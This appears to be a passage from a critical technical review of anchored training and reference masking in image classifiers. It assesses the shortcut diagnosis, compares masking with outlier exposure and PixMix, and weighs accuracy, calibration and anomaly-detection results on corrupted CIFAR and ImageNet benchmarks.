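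The anchored networks beat ordinary ones by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, but the size of the reference set made very little difference. On their project page, the researchers give "NO" as the short answer to whether anchoring makes use of the variety of references.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues also compared three inference rules on CIFAR-100-C, to check whether the fault lay in how they used the networks after training. The first rule uses a single reference, and the second averages the predictions from ten random references. The third searches 50 candidates for the reference that suits each image best, an idea from bilinear transduction, a method for predicting outside the training range. Averaging took longer than using a single reference, and the search took far longer than averaging. The three accuracies were statistically similar, so they concluded that the problem lay in training.

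The curve could be flat even if nothing is wrong. The correct label never depends on the reference, so five references may be enough for the network to learn all it can from them. The better reason to suspect a fault is that masking later raised accuracy when the reference set was large.

### Too many pairs to see

Narayanaswamy and colleagues argue that the network is more likely to overlook the reference when training samples only a small fraction of the possible input-reference pairs. If 50,000 images serve as both inputs and references, they form 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Training on CIFAR runs for 200 epochs and uses each image once per epoch with one reference, which makes 10 million pairs, or 0.4% of the total. On ImageNet, 1.3 million images form about 1.7 trillion pairs, and 330 epochs cover about 0.025% of them.

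An example with two classes shows what the network would then be doing. Suppose that inputs and references are each −1 or +1, and that the class is the sign of the input:

| Input | Reference | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +2 |
| +1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 |

A residual of 2 always means the positive class and −2 always means the negative class. A rule that looks only at the residual has to guess at 0, so it is right 75% of the time. If the reference is 3 and the input is 1, the residual is −2 and the rule gives the wrong class, negative. A network that adds the reference back gets 3 − 2 = 1 and classifies the input correctly.

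The residual also has a head start in training. Suppose a linear model predicts the input as $a\,r + b\,d$, where $r$ is the reference and $d$ the residual, and learns by gradient descent on half the squared error with both weights starting at zero. For the four pairs above, the weights change at the rates

$$\dot a = b - a \qquad\qquad \dot b = 1 + a - 2b$$

At first only $b$ changes, because the reference alone is unrelated to the class. After two steps of size 0.1, $b$ is 0.18 and $a$ is 0.01. But as $b$ grows, it makes $a$ grow too, and both weights end at 1, where the model correctly adds reference and residual. So this model follows the residual-only rule only early in training. A deep network could keep following it, but the linear model is no evidence that it would.

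The count doesn't make it very likely either. No network sees more than a tiny share of its possible inputs, and the rule needed here, addition, is the same for every pair. Mixup draws on the same 2.5 billion pairs of CIFAR images and samples them just as thinly, yet it raised accuracy in the ResNet-50 comparison by Xie and colleagues. The reference-set experiment is also some evidence against the argument. With 5 references there are only 250,000 pairs, and training covers each about 40 times. If reducing coverage from that level to 0.4% did serious harm, accuracy should have fallen as the reference set grew, unless the benefit of more variety happened to cancel the harm at every size.

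Covering every CIFAR pair once would take 50,000 epochs, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues argue that training longer can't solve the problem. They report no experiment that tests this, though even a run of 400 or 800 epochs would have shown whether accuracy moves in the expected direction.

### How reference masking works

For each batch, the training code decides at random, with probability $\alpha$, whether to mask. Without masking, the network receives $(r,\, x-r)$ and trains on the true label $y$ as usual. With masking, it receives $(0,\, x-r)$. The residual stays as it was, and the target becomes the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. On average, the loss is

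$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\bigl(y,\, f(r,\, x-r)\bigr) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\bigl(u,\, f(0,\, x-r)\bigr)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. Narayanaswamy and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 on ImageNet, which masks about every fifth batch, and to 0.25 on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, that rate kept accuracy on ordinary validation images close to that of standard training. Masking adds no computation, but the masked batches teach the network nothing about the labels. At a rate of 0.25, 200 epochs contain only 150 epochs' worth of labelled training.

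A network that ignores the reference gives the same output for $(r, d)$ and $(0, d)$, so it can't fit the true label on the first and the uniform target on the second. To fit both, a network has to use the reference.

Masking doesn't rule out the shortcut it targets, because a network can respond to the reference without using it properly. It could check whether the reference is all zeros, which is very easy to detect, give a uniform answer if so, and otherwise keep reading the class from the residual. A stricter version would keep the residual but replace the reference with another training image, so that checking for zeros would not be enough.

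Masking hurts performance when the reference set is small. With 50 references or fewer, the masked networks underfitted and lost accuracy on corrupted images. Narayanaswamy and colleagues explain that training can cover all the pairs in a set this small, so there is little risk of a shortcut and the masked batches only displace useful ones. They recommend a lower masking rate for small sets. A rate of zero restores the original anchored training.

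### Do unmasked networks ignore the reference?

Narayanaswamy and colleagues infer the shortcut from the flat curve and from the success of masking, and they don't test for it directly. Their one relevant ablation varies the masking rate for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with the full training set as references:

| Masking rate | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
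| 0 | 77.21% | 51.01% |
| 0.25 | 77.89% | 53.77% |
| 0.5 | 76.97% | 52.61% |
| 0.75 | 75.40% | 52.30% |
| 1.0 | 57.90% | 35.40% |

Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe the network in the last row as learning solely from residuals. It classified 57.90% of ordinary test images correctly, while the unmasked network classified 77.21% correctly. If 58% is roughly the best that residuals alone allow, the unmasked network must be using the reference to get at least 19 in every 100 images right.

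However, at a rate of 1.0 the published algorithm masks every batch and gives it a uniform target, so the network would never be trained on a true label and would score about 1% on 100 classes. The actual run must have differed from the algorithm, most likely by keeping the true labels. It is also unclear whether the network was given real references at test time. If it was, the untrained weights on its reference channels may have lowered the score, and the 57.90% score would understate the information in the residuals. Rerunning the ablation with a fully specified procedure would settle both questions.

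The comparison of inference rules is also evidence against a strong form of the diagnosis. A residual-only rule makes different mistakes with different references, so averaging over references should make it much more accurate. In the two-class example, averaging the probabilities over ten random references would raise its accuracy from 75% to more than 99.9%, because one reference of the opposite sign is enough to identify the class. On CIFAR-100-C, averaging over ten references barely changed accuracy. This result led Narayanaswamy and colleagues to look for a fault in training, but it suggests that their networks were already recovering the input fairly well.

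A similar problem arises in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the second follows from the first. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis still does better than chance, so researchers suspected that full models ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited the context so that the correct answer changed, and found that full models could follow the change. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends such tests to more tasks and reports more mixed results, with reliance on part of the input depending on the task and the data. So an informative residual isn't enough to determine whether an anchored network ignores the reference.

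A comparable test for anchored training would take little compute. Using an image as its own reference produces the pair $(x, 0)$, whose residual is blank. A network that ignored the reference could only guess, while one that adds the two parts would classify the image as usual. A network trained like Δ-UQ would already have seen such pairs, because shuffling a batch to assign references leaves one image, on average, paired with itself. Running this test on networks trained with and without masking would show whether masking changes how much they use the reference.

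### An unusual kind of shortcut

Most known shortcuts are easier to learn than the correct rule, or fit more of the training data than they should. For example, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) recounts that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet often rely on local texture, whereas people rely on shape. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments by Hermann and colleagues in which models relied more on easy linear features than on difficult nonlinear ones, even when the nonlinear ones predicted the label better.

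Anchored training doesn't fit this pattern well. The complete rule is barely harder to learn than the shortcut, since the first layer can add the two parts. A network that ignored the reference would also do badly on ordinary test photographs, unlike one that recognises cows by the grass under them. Yet the unmasked anchored ResNet-18 scored 77.21% on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, close to the standard network's 77.6%.

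It is easier to believe a milder version of the diagnosis, that the network uses both parts but relies too much on the residual. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) offers some indirect support for this. It analyses linear networks with the neural tangent kernel and treats the kernel's eigenfunctions, patterns that the network learns at different speeds, as the network's features. When some clusters of examples far outnumber others, the shortcuts correspond to the eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues, which the network learns faster. These features still strongly influenced the output after training, and experiments with a two-layer ReLU network and a ResNet-18 agreed with the analysis.

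In the linear model of the two-class example, the combination that training learns fastest also depends mostly on the residual. A lasting bias towards the residual is therefore plausible in a deep network. But the shortcuts that Lim and colleagues describe come from unequal numbers of examples, and anchored training has no such imbalance because it picks references without regard to class.

A tilt of this kind would be hard to find by inspecting weights. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that shortcuts in vision networks spread through the whole network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the misleading cue and deep layers mostly forgetting the useful one. Comparing the first layer's weights for the reference and the residual would miss whatever later layers do, so a test has to examine the network's outputs. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning* notes that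 existing studies lack a precise definition separating core features from shortcuts, but for an anchored network the core rule is known, which is to add the reference to the residual.

### Is a uniform target too strict?

A sample can often be identified from its residual alone, although Narayanaswamy and colleagues justify the uniform target by writing that "a sample should not be identifiable without considering the reference". In the two-class example, the correct probabilities of the positive class for residuals of 2, 0 and −2 are 1, 0.5 and 0, but masking sets all three to 0.5. With photographs, $x - r$ looks like one picture with the negative of another laid over it, and a person can often make out both. If the 57.90% in the ablation does come from residuals alone, they contain a great deal of information about the class.

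*Knockout* (2024) also replaces part of the input with a placeholder during training, but it keeps the true label, so the network learns the correct probabilities given whatever remains. On the masked pairs in the example, it would learn 1, 0.5 and 0. These probabilities are correct when the reference is missing, but learning them trains the network to predict from the residual. The uniform target is wrong as a probability and makes sense only as a penalty for predicting from the residual.

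The strictness offers another explanation for the underfitting with small reference sets. With only one reference, the residual completely determines the input. With five, $x - r$ is the original photograph minus one of five familiar images. The uniform target trains the network to treat these almost fully recognisable images as unrecognisable, while the unmasked batches train it to classify the same residuals. This conflict would reduce accuracy whether or not a shortcut was likely, so we can't tell from the underfitting which explanation is right.

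Zero is also a poor placeholder because, as Narayanaswamy and colleagues acknowledge, a zero image can be a valid reference. An input of 2 with a reference of 0 gives the pair (0, 2), and so does an input of 1 with a masked reference of −1. The network should give a confident positive answer in the first case and a uniform one in the second, but it receives the same pair in both. The theory in *Knockout* avoids this by using a placeholder outside the data's range. An extra input channel that marks masked pairs would also work.

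With photographs, the clash is mostly harmless during training, because no ordinary photograph is all zeros and a superimposed image rarely looks like a single photograph. At inference, however, a reference that is all zeros or close to it could make a masked network treat a normal image as a masked one and lose confidence in its prediction. Thiagarajan and colleagues used an all-zero reference in one of their ImageNet tests. Narayanaswamy and colleagues mention the average of the reference set as a possible single reference, which is close to all zeros if the images have been rescaled to have a mean of zero, as is common. Using a real training image as the reference avoids the risk.

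### Uniform labels without anchoring

The pair $(0,\, x-r)$ is also exactly what an anchored network would receive if someone showed it the superimposed image $x - r$ with a zero reference. Reference masking is therefore a form of outlier exposure, an older technique that trains a classifier to give uniform answers on strange images so that it can detect anomalies. For an ordinary network with outliers $x'$, the loss is

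$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(y,\, f(x)\bigr) + \lambda\,\text{CE}\bigl(u,\, f(x')\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers. Reference masking has the same two terms, with $x' = x - r$. Perhaps the gain comes from the uniform labels and has nothing to do with how the network uses the reference.

*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers cut training images into patches and shuffled the patches or rotated each one at random, until people could rarely recognise the object. Vision transformers still classified many of these images correctly and with high confidence. A transformer trained only on shuffled images reached 79.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, about 5 points below normal, but lost 17 points on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings.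 The features that survive shuffling are therefore useful on familiar images but unreliable on other kinds.

Qin and colleagues then trained on normal images with true labels and on scrambled ones with uniform labels. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 50.8% to 52.4% for one transformer and from 46.7% to 47.9% for another, and accuracy on ordinary images also rose slightly. On CIFAR-100-C, a pretrained transformer's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.0%. This 2.4-point gain is close to the 2.8 points that masking added to an anchored ResNet-18 on the same benchmark, although the networks are very different. Both methods tended to help more on more heavily corrupted images.

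This rival explanation also involves a shortcut, in this case reliance on local texture. Qin and colleagues think that uniform labels discourage this reliance, and their method reduced a measure of texture bias from 71.7% to 66.5%. A superimposed image still contains the textures of both photographs, so masking may work in the same way. The uniform target may not be essential, because pushing the predictions for normal and scrambled images apart worked about as well.

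However, uniform labels don't always help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with natural photographs as the outliers. It became better at detecting most kinds of anomaly, but its accuracy dropped by more than 10% on shifted images and also fell on ordinary images. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also notes that outlier exposure often lowers ordinary accuracy. The choice of outliers matters, and it is hard to predict whether superimposed images would help or hurt, because they have mixed-up textures, as scrambled images do, but keep the outline of a real object, as photographs do.

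Outlier exposure can also lower confidence in general. *AOE* (2026) proves that each training step towards a uniform target shrinks the differences between the logits. If two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their logits are 2.2 apart, and a step of size 1 taken directly on the logits reduces the gap to 1.4. Since masked and unmasked pairs share weights, some of this shrinkage may carry over to normal images. Masking could then improve the calibration of an overconfident network without improving its use of the reference.

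Something similar has happened in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. Models often guessed from the wording of the question, so two methods, HINT and SCR, trained them to attend to the regions that people considered relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated this with the wrong regions. On a test designed to defeat guessing, the accuracies were:

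| Training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed during training | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The baseline scored 40.1%, so both methods helped a great deal, but the choice of regions made no difference. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on a fixed 1% of the training data, which reached 48.9%. The methods had worked by reducing the models' reliance on the guessing patterns, which also lowered accuracy on a dataset where those patterns still held.

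On CIFAR-100, masking at the recommended rate slightly raised accuracy on ordinary images, so that trade-off didn't appear. But the uniform labels of Qin and colleagues also raised ordinary accuracy, so this result doesn't separate the two explanations. Narayanaswamy and colleagues also found that masked networks sit in flatter regions of the accuracy landscape, where small changes to the weights reduce accuracy less, but many regularisers could have that effect.

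Adapting Shrestha and colleagues' experiment to anchoring would separate these explanations. An ordinary network, with no reference channels, would train on superimposed images with uniform labels in a quarter of its batches. If it improved as much on corrupted images as the masked network did, the reference would contribute little to the improvement. If it did not improve or got worse, as the network exposed to natural photographs did, the shortcut diagnosis would look much stronger. Narayanaswamy and colleagues do not report this experiment.

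## Anchored vision models tested on corrupted images, calibration and anomalies

Masked networks may be better than ordinary ones even if masking doesn't work for the reason its inventors give. Narayanaswamy and colleagues compared networks trained in three ways (standard, anchored, and anchored with masking) on corrupted images, calibration and anomaly detection. The whole training set served as references, but at test time each anchored network used a single random one, so it needed only one forward pass per image, like the standard networks. With a single reference, there are no predictions from different references to compare, so these tests leave out the uncertainty estimate for which Thiagarajan and colleagues introduced anchoring.

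### Accuracy on corrupted images

The smaller networks were a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet with only 2.2 million weights. Besides CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the tests included CIFAR-10-$\bar{C}$ and CIFAR-100-$\bar{C}$, which apply ten other kinds of synthetic noise. The accuracies in percent, with severity 5 as the strongest corruption, were:

| Network and training data | Test images | Standard | Plain anchored | Masked anchored |
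|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.15 | 94.92 | 95.72 |
| | C, severity 5 | 58.72 | 59.82 | 67.26 |
| | $\bar{C}$, severity 5 | 60.31 | 61.52 | 65.43 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 77.60 | 77.21 | 77.89 |
| | C, severity 5 | 34.13 | 34.79 | 38.66 |
| | $\bar{C}$, severity 5 | 32.27 | 32.72 | 36.81 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.48 | 76.67 | 77.03 |
| | C, severity 5 | 30.05 | 32.75 | 35.52 |
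| | $\bar{C}$, severity 5 | 31.06 | 31.11 | 35.29 |

The largest gain was 8.5 points, for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, and masking accounted for 7.4 of them. The same network gained only 1.5 points at severity 1. Plain anchoring helped neither ResNet-18 much. For the wide ResNet, it accounted for about half of the gain on CIFAR-100-C but almost none of the gain on $\bar{C}$.

On ImageNet, Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained four transformers: a standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and three sizes of SWINv2, a transformer that applies attention within local windows of the image. SWINv2-T has 28 million weights, SWINv2-S has 50 million and SWINv2-B has 88 million. They added two tests without artificial corruption, ImageNet-R (artistic renderings) and ImageNet-S (black-and-white sketches). Each cell gives the accuracy with standard, plain anchored and masked anchored training, in that order:

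| Test images | SWINv2-T | SWINv2-S | ViT-B/16 | SWINv2-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.07 / 82.26 / 82.03 | 83.71 / 84.00 / 83.68 | 81.07 / 80.57 / 80.76 | 84.11 / 84.06 / 84.09 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 71.63 / 72.32 / 72.13 | 74.48 / 74.75 / 74.70 | 72.37 / 72.64 / 72.52 | 74.45 / 74.95 / 75.24 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 35.66 / 37.41 / 38.58 | 42.85 / 43.14 / 44.33 | 41.09 / 43.48 / 44.52 | 41.87 / 43.80 / 45.19 |
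| ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, severity 5 | 46.54 / 48.14 / 51.76 | 53.70 / 55.19 / 58.25 | 50.07 / 51.46 / 54.94 | 53.75 / 54.81 / 58.77 |
| ImageNet-R | 40.84 / 40.36 / 41.17 | 45.17 / 45.95 / 46.63 | 44.06 / 45.56 / 46.39 | 45.70 / 47.60 / 48.16 |
| ImageNet-S | 27.08 / 27.56 / 27.68 | 32.25 / 32.08 / 33.30 | 29.40 / 32.32 / 33.00 | 31.91 / 33.42 / 33.34 |

At severity 5 of ImageNet-C, the masked networks beat the standard ones by 1.5 to 3.4 points, and plain anchoring provided more than half of that gain in three of the four networks. On ordinary images, the masked networks scored 0.02 to 0.31 points lower than the standard ones. A loss of 0.03 points is negligible, since it amounts to 15 images out of 50,000. The ViT lost 0.31 points, or 155 images, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues list this loss as a limitation.

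They also state that larger networks benefit more. This is true on the renderings and sketches, where the gains rise steadily from SWINv2-T to SWINv2-B. But on ImageNet-C the middle network gains least at every severity, and on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ the smallest network gains most at every severity. With only three network sizes and inconsistent results across tests, the evidence for a trend is weak.

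### Where the ImageNet baselines came from

The standard transformers are probably downloaded checkpoints, although the paper doesn't say so. PyTorch's public weights score 84.112% on ImageNet for SWINv2-B (*torchvision.models.swin v2 b*) and 82.072% for SWINv2-T (*torchvision.models.swin v2 t*). Rounded to two decimals, these are exactly the accuracies of the standard models above, and separate training runs would be unlikely to match that closely twice.

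If so, the effect of any difference between PyTorch's training recipe and the one for the anchored networks would be counted as a benefit of anchoring. The anchored recipe includes AugMix, an augmentation that mixes several altered copies of an image and is known to help on corrupted images. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ from 61.0% to 56.5%. Masked anchoring gains about as much on the same images, so even one undocumented difference could matter.

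The anchored transformers also trained for longer than the standard ones (330 epochs versus 300), which could explain part of plain anchoring's lead. The extra training is a weaker explanation for the masked networks, because a fifth of their batches are used for masking, leaving only about 264 epochs' worth of labelled training.

Comparing masked with plain anchoring avoids most of these problems, since both have the same listed recipe and number of epochs. At severity 5, masking added 1.0 to 1.4 points on ImageNet-C and 3.1 to 4.0 points on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$. These gains are similar across the four networks and are the best-supported ImageNet result in the paper. At severity 1, masking still added 0.4 to 0.8 points on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, but three of the four networks did slightly worse with it on ImageNet-C.

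None of the accuracy tables has error bars, although Narayanaswamy and colleagues state in the paper's checklist that they used multiple seeds and report error bars. Readers therefore can't tell how much any of these accuracies would change in a second run. The consistency of the results partly makes up for this. All seven masked networks beat their standard counterparts on every shifted test set at every severity. These 78 comparisons are far from independent, because they involve only seven pairs of networks. If each pair were a coin toss, masking would win all seven once in 128 tries. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the gains, though it could account for a good part of the smaller ones.

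### Calibration improves only slightly

For calibration, Narayanaswamy and colleagues report the smoothed ECE, which replaces the fixed bins of ordinary ECE with a weighted average over nearby confidences, so the result doesn't depend on the number of bins. They averaged it over the shifted ImageNet test sets:

| Network | Standard | Plain anchored | Masked anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWINv2-T | 0.121 ± 0.034 | 0.121 ± 0.032 | 0.117 ± 0.027 |
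| SWINv2-S | 0.126 ± 0.039 | 0.122 ± 0.045 | 0.119 ± 0.041 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.109 ± 0.037 | 0.106 ± 0.035 | 0.105 ± 0.028 |
| SWINv2-B | 0.132 ± 0.055 | 0.129 ± 0.058 | 0.124 ± 0.051 |

The best result is a drop of 0.008, for SWINv2-B. The much larger spread of about 0.05 is the standard deviation across test sets, not across training runs, so it doesn't show whether the drop is reliable. If a network had an ECE of 0.08 on one test set and 0.18 on another, and a new training method lowered both by 0.008, the spread would still be 0.05. A useful test would take the difference on each test set separately and repeat the training several times.

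*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* reports that EUA-Cal lowered the ECE of a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 from 9.56% to 0.89%. The standard deviations were below 0.1 points, so the improvement is clear without a significance test. The sizes of the two gains aren't comparable, though, because EUA-Cal's was measured on ordinary test images, which are easier to calibrate on than corrupted ones.

The gain from anchoring, if real, is small. SWINv2-B's confidence is off by about 12 points on average after masked training, compared with 13 before.

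Higher accuracy might also explain the whole improvement in calibration. SWINv2-B's accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points over the twelve shifted test conditions. If the standard network was overconfident on these images, raising accuracy without changing confidence would have shrunk the gap between the two by 2.6 points. The gap shrank by only 0.8 points, so the masked network's confidence must have risen too. This calculation doesn't hold if the network was underconfident on some test sets, which is possible after training with mixup and label smoothing. The smoothed ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the network was overconfident or underconfident.

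The comparison does not include temperature scaling, which takes very little computation and could well produce a change of 0.008 by itself. It could also make calibration worse, as it did for some recent models that Hekler and colleagues tested on badly corrupted images.

### Anomalies

The anomaly tests rank images by the energy score. NINCO is a recent collection of images that resemble ImageNet's but belong to none of its classes. The older benchmark averages three datasets: iSUN, Textures and Places365. The AUROC values in percent were:

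| Network | NINCO: standard | NINCO: masked | Older sets: standard | Older sets: plain | Older sets: masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWINv2-T | 77.46 | 78.49 | 76.54 | 76.69 | 77.65 |
| SWINv2-S | 74.73 | 78.47 | 77.13 | 81.74 | 79.56 |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.98 | 70.32 | 77.29 | 76.07 | 76.88 |
| SWINv2-B | 72.13 | 74.53 | 75.89 | 78.20 | 78.91 |

All four networks improved on NINCO. The ViT gained most, but it started from a very weak 65.98% and still ranks about three in ten pairs of anomalous and normal images in the wrong order. There are no NINCO results for plain anchoring, so masking may not be the cause of these gains. On the older sets, plain anchoring was two points better than masking for SWINv2-S, and the masked ViT did slightly worse than the standard one.

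Individual results vary a lot around the averages. Masked training improved detection on Places365 for every network, by 7.7 points for SWINv2-B. On iSUN and on Textures, it helped two networks and hurt the other two. Narayanaswamy and colleagues think anchored networks are better at recognising unfamiliar residuals, but if that explained the gains, they should be more even.

The training recipe may also have put the energy score at a disadvantage. The ImageNet recipes for all four transformers include mixup, which lowered the anomaly AUROC from 79.7% to 72.2% in the ResNet-50 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues. A different detector, or a recipe without mixup, might leave less room for improvement. One obvious alternative detector would run each image with several references and measure how much the predictions disagree, as earlier anchoring work did. This would take little effort because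 the networks already exist.

### New tasks, wrong labels and flat optima

A linear probe tests whether a pretrained network's features are useful for other tasks by freezing the network and training only a new linear layer on top. Accuracy rose on all five new datasets with the masked ViT, for example from 80.10% to 82.78% on CIFAR-100 and from 58.54% to 61.15% on a dataset of car models.

A harder test changes the style of the images between training and testing. Narayanaswamy and colleagues used DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings of the same 345 kinds of object. A probe trained on photographs scored 28.02% on sketches with the masked network and 25.85% with the standard one. A probe trained on sketches scored 44.81% on photographs with the masked network and 41.35% with the standard one. Across all eleven probe tests, the masked network's average gain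 was 1.8 points.

But the linear layer was also anchored, with a masking rate of 0.4, so both the features and the probe's training differ from the baseline. Training the same ordinary probe on both networks would show the effect of the features alone. The tests also leave out the plain anchored ViT, which achieved 2.9 points of the masked network's 3.6-point gain on ImageNet-S and might have done nearly as well here.

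Anchoring uses training images as references but ignores their labels, so a mislabelled image is as good a reference as any other. To check this, Narayanaswamy and colleagues randomly changed up to 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels before training a ResNet-18. At 20%, the masked network was about 4 points more accurate on corrupted images than the other two. Its lead over the standard network was already 3.3 points with correct labels, so masking keeps its advantage when labels are wrong but does little specifically to counter them.

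The evidence on flatness comes from the same network. Starting from the trained weights, the researchers changed them by varying amounts along two directions and plotted accuracy on CIFAR-100-C as a heat map. The region of high accuracy was wider for the masked network. The maps don't justify the researchers' conclusion that this explains its better generalisation, because they cover only two directions in a space of about 11 million dimensions and come with no numerical measure of width. They also plot the same accuracy they are supposed to explain. A correlation across many networks would be more convincing than three maps.

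### PixMix and the trade-offs between safety measures

Augmentation is the usual way to prepare a network for corrupted images, so a new protocol should improve results beyond what augmentation achieves alone. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with four kinds of augmentation and tested it on corrupted images at severity 5. RandAugment and TrivialAugment apply randomly chosen standard alterations, such as rotations and colour changes.

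| Augmentation | Standard | Plain anchored | Masked anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple geometric changes | 33.98 | 34.43 | 38.06 |
| TrivialAugment | 47.42 | 47.98 | 51.22 |
| RandAugment | 49.74 | 50.15 | 53.70 |
| PixMix | 58.57 | 58.38 | 59.60 |

Masking adds about 4 points to each of the first three augmentations but only 1 to PixMix. The choice of augmentation matters far more than anchoring. Switching from simple augmentations to PixMix adds almost 25 points, and an ordinary network with PixMix scores well above a masked one with RandAugment.

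PixMix mixes training photographs with structurally complex pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images that strongly activate particular units of a network. PixMix first applies a standard alteration to the photograph with probability one half. It then runs up to four rounds of mixing. Each round combines the result with either one of the collected pictures or an altered copy of the photograph, by addition or multiplication. PixMix keeps the photograph's label, rather than blending labels as Mixup does, because a fractal has no class to blend in.

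The method grew out of a concern about trade-offs. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to improve five measures at once, because earlier methods often improved one at the expense of another. With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the results in percent were:

| Measure | Standard | Mixup | AugMix | Outlier exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on corrupted images | 50.0 | 48.0 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 30.5 |
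| Changed answers between similar frames | 10.7 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| Error under adversarial attack | 96.8 | 97.4 | 95.6 | 97.2 | 92.9 |
| Calibration error on corrupted images | 31.2 | 13.0 | 18.8 | 15.2 | 8.1 |
| Anomaly AUROC (higher is better) | 77.7 | 71.7 | 84.9 | 90.3 | 89.3 |

The second row comes from short sequences in which the image changes gradually, so a stable network's prediction should stay the same. The adversarial attack changes each pixel by at most 2/255, choosing the changes that most degrade the network's predictions. Mixup more than halved the calibration error but made anomalies harder to detect. Outlier exposure detected anomalies best but did slightly worse than standard training on corrupted images.

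PixMix improved all five measures, although it still got 93% of the images wrong in the adversarial test. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the first augmentation to beat the baseline on every measure on ImageNet, but their own results show that AugMix and AutoAugment (which searches for a good combination of alterations) also do so, mostly by smaller margins. Although trade-offs between safety measures are common, these results show that they can be avoided.

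Masking adds little to PixMix, and this seems more likely to be because the methods overlap than because PixMix leaves fewer errors to fix. Masking removed only 2.5% of the remaining errors with PixMix, compared with 6% with simple augmentation and 8% with RandAugment, so the proportion it removed was smaller too. Anchoring feeds the network a photograph minus another photograph, and PixMix feeds it a photograph overlaid with a fractal, so both train it on images with foreign structure added. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ordinary photographs as the overlay, PixMix did worse on corrupted images (34.5% error, compared with 30.5%). If fractals are the better overlay, anchoring with photographs may add little to a network already trained with PixMix.

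The two methods might also conflict, since PixMix trains the model to predict the true label on an overlaid image, while masking trains it to make a uniform prediction. Nobody has tested either explanation.

The last point of gain might not be real. The first row of the augmentation table appears to repeat the main CIFAR-100 experiment, with the same network and similar augmentation. The standard network scored 33.98% in the table and 34.13% in the main experiment, and the masked one scored 38.06% and 38.66%. If two such runs can differ by up to 0.6 points, a single gain of 1.0 points is weak evidence, and a gain of 4 points is much more reliable.

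### Missing baselines and use in practice

The 2024 comparison omits deep ensembles, which *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still calls the empirical state of the art in large-scale settings. An anchored network with a single reference needs much less compute, so it can be worthwhile without matching an ensemble, but users can't tell how much reliability they would lose by choosing it.

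Large pretrained models are the more serious omission. Narayanaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the best accuracy on shifted data often comes from fine-tuning such models, or from "model soups", which average the weights of several fine-tuned networks. They suggest combining anchoring with these approaches. Apart from the linear probes, they trained all their networks from scratch on CIFAR or ImageNet. A gain of two or three points there may not carry over to a model pretrained on far more images, since the benefit shrank with PixMix, when the starting point was stronger.

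The ViT lost accuracy on ordinary images and did worse on the older anomaly sets, which makes it a mild counterexample to the project page's claim that anchored training does not compromise performance. The experiments covered only three of the five measures that Hendrycks and colleagues used, so nothing is known about how masking affects resistance to adversarial attacks or the consistency of predictions from frame to frame.

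Even the favourable results don't settle whether a network is fit to deploy. At severity 5 of ImageNet-C, the best masked transformer is wrong on more than half of the images, so it matters whether it can pass its doubtful answers to a person. None of these measures tests that directly, and the ImageNet recipes include label smoothing, which Xia and colleagues found to damage this ability. A user can't work out from the AUROC where to set the alarm threshold or how many false alarms to expect. Real cameras can also fail in ways that no list of artificial corruptions includes.

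### Tests since 2024

There appear to be no independent tests of anchored vision models from 2025 or 2026, even though Narayanaswamy (2024) publicly released the code in October 2024. The release includes a wrapper that converts an existing network and scripts for the evaluation. So the image results still come from a single research group. The best-supported result, the gain from masking on heavily corrupted images, would be a good one for outside researchers to test first.

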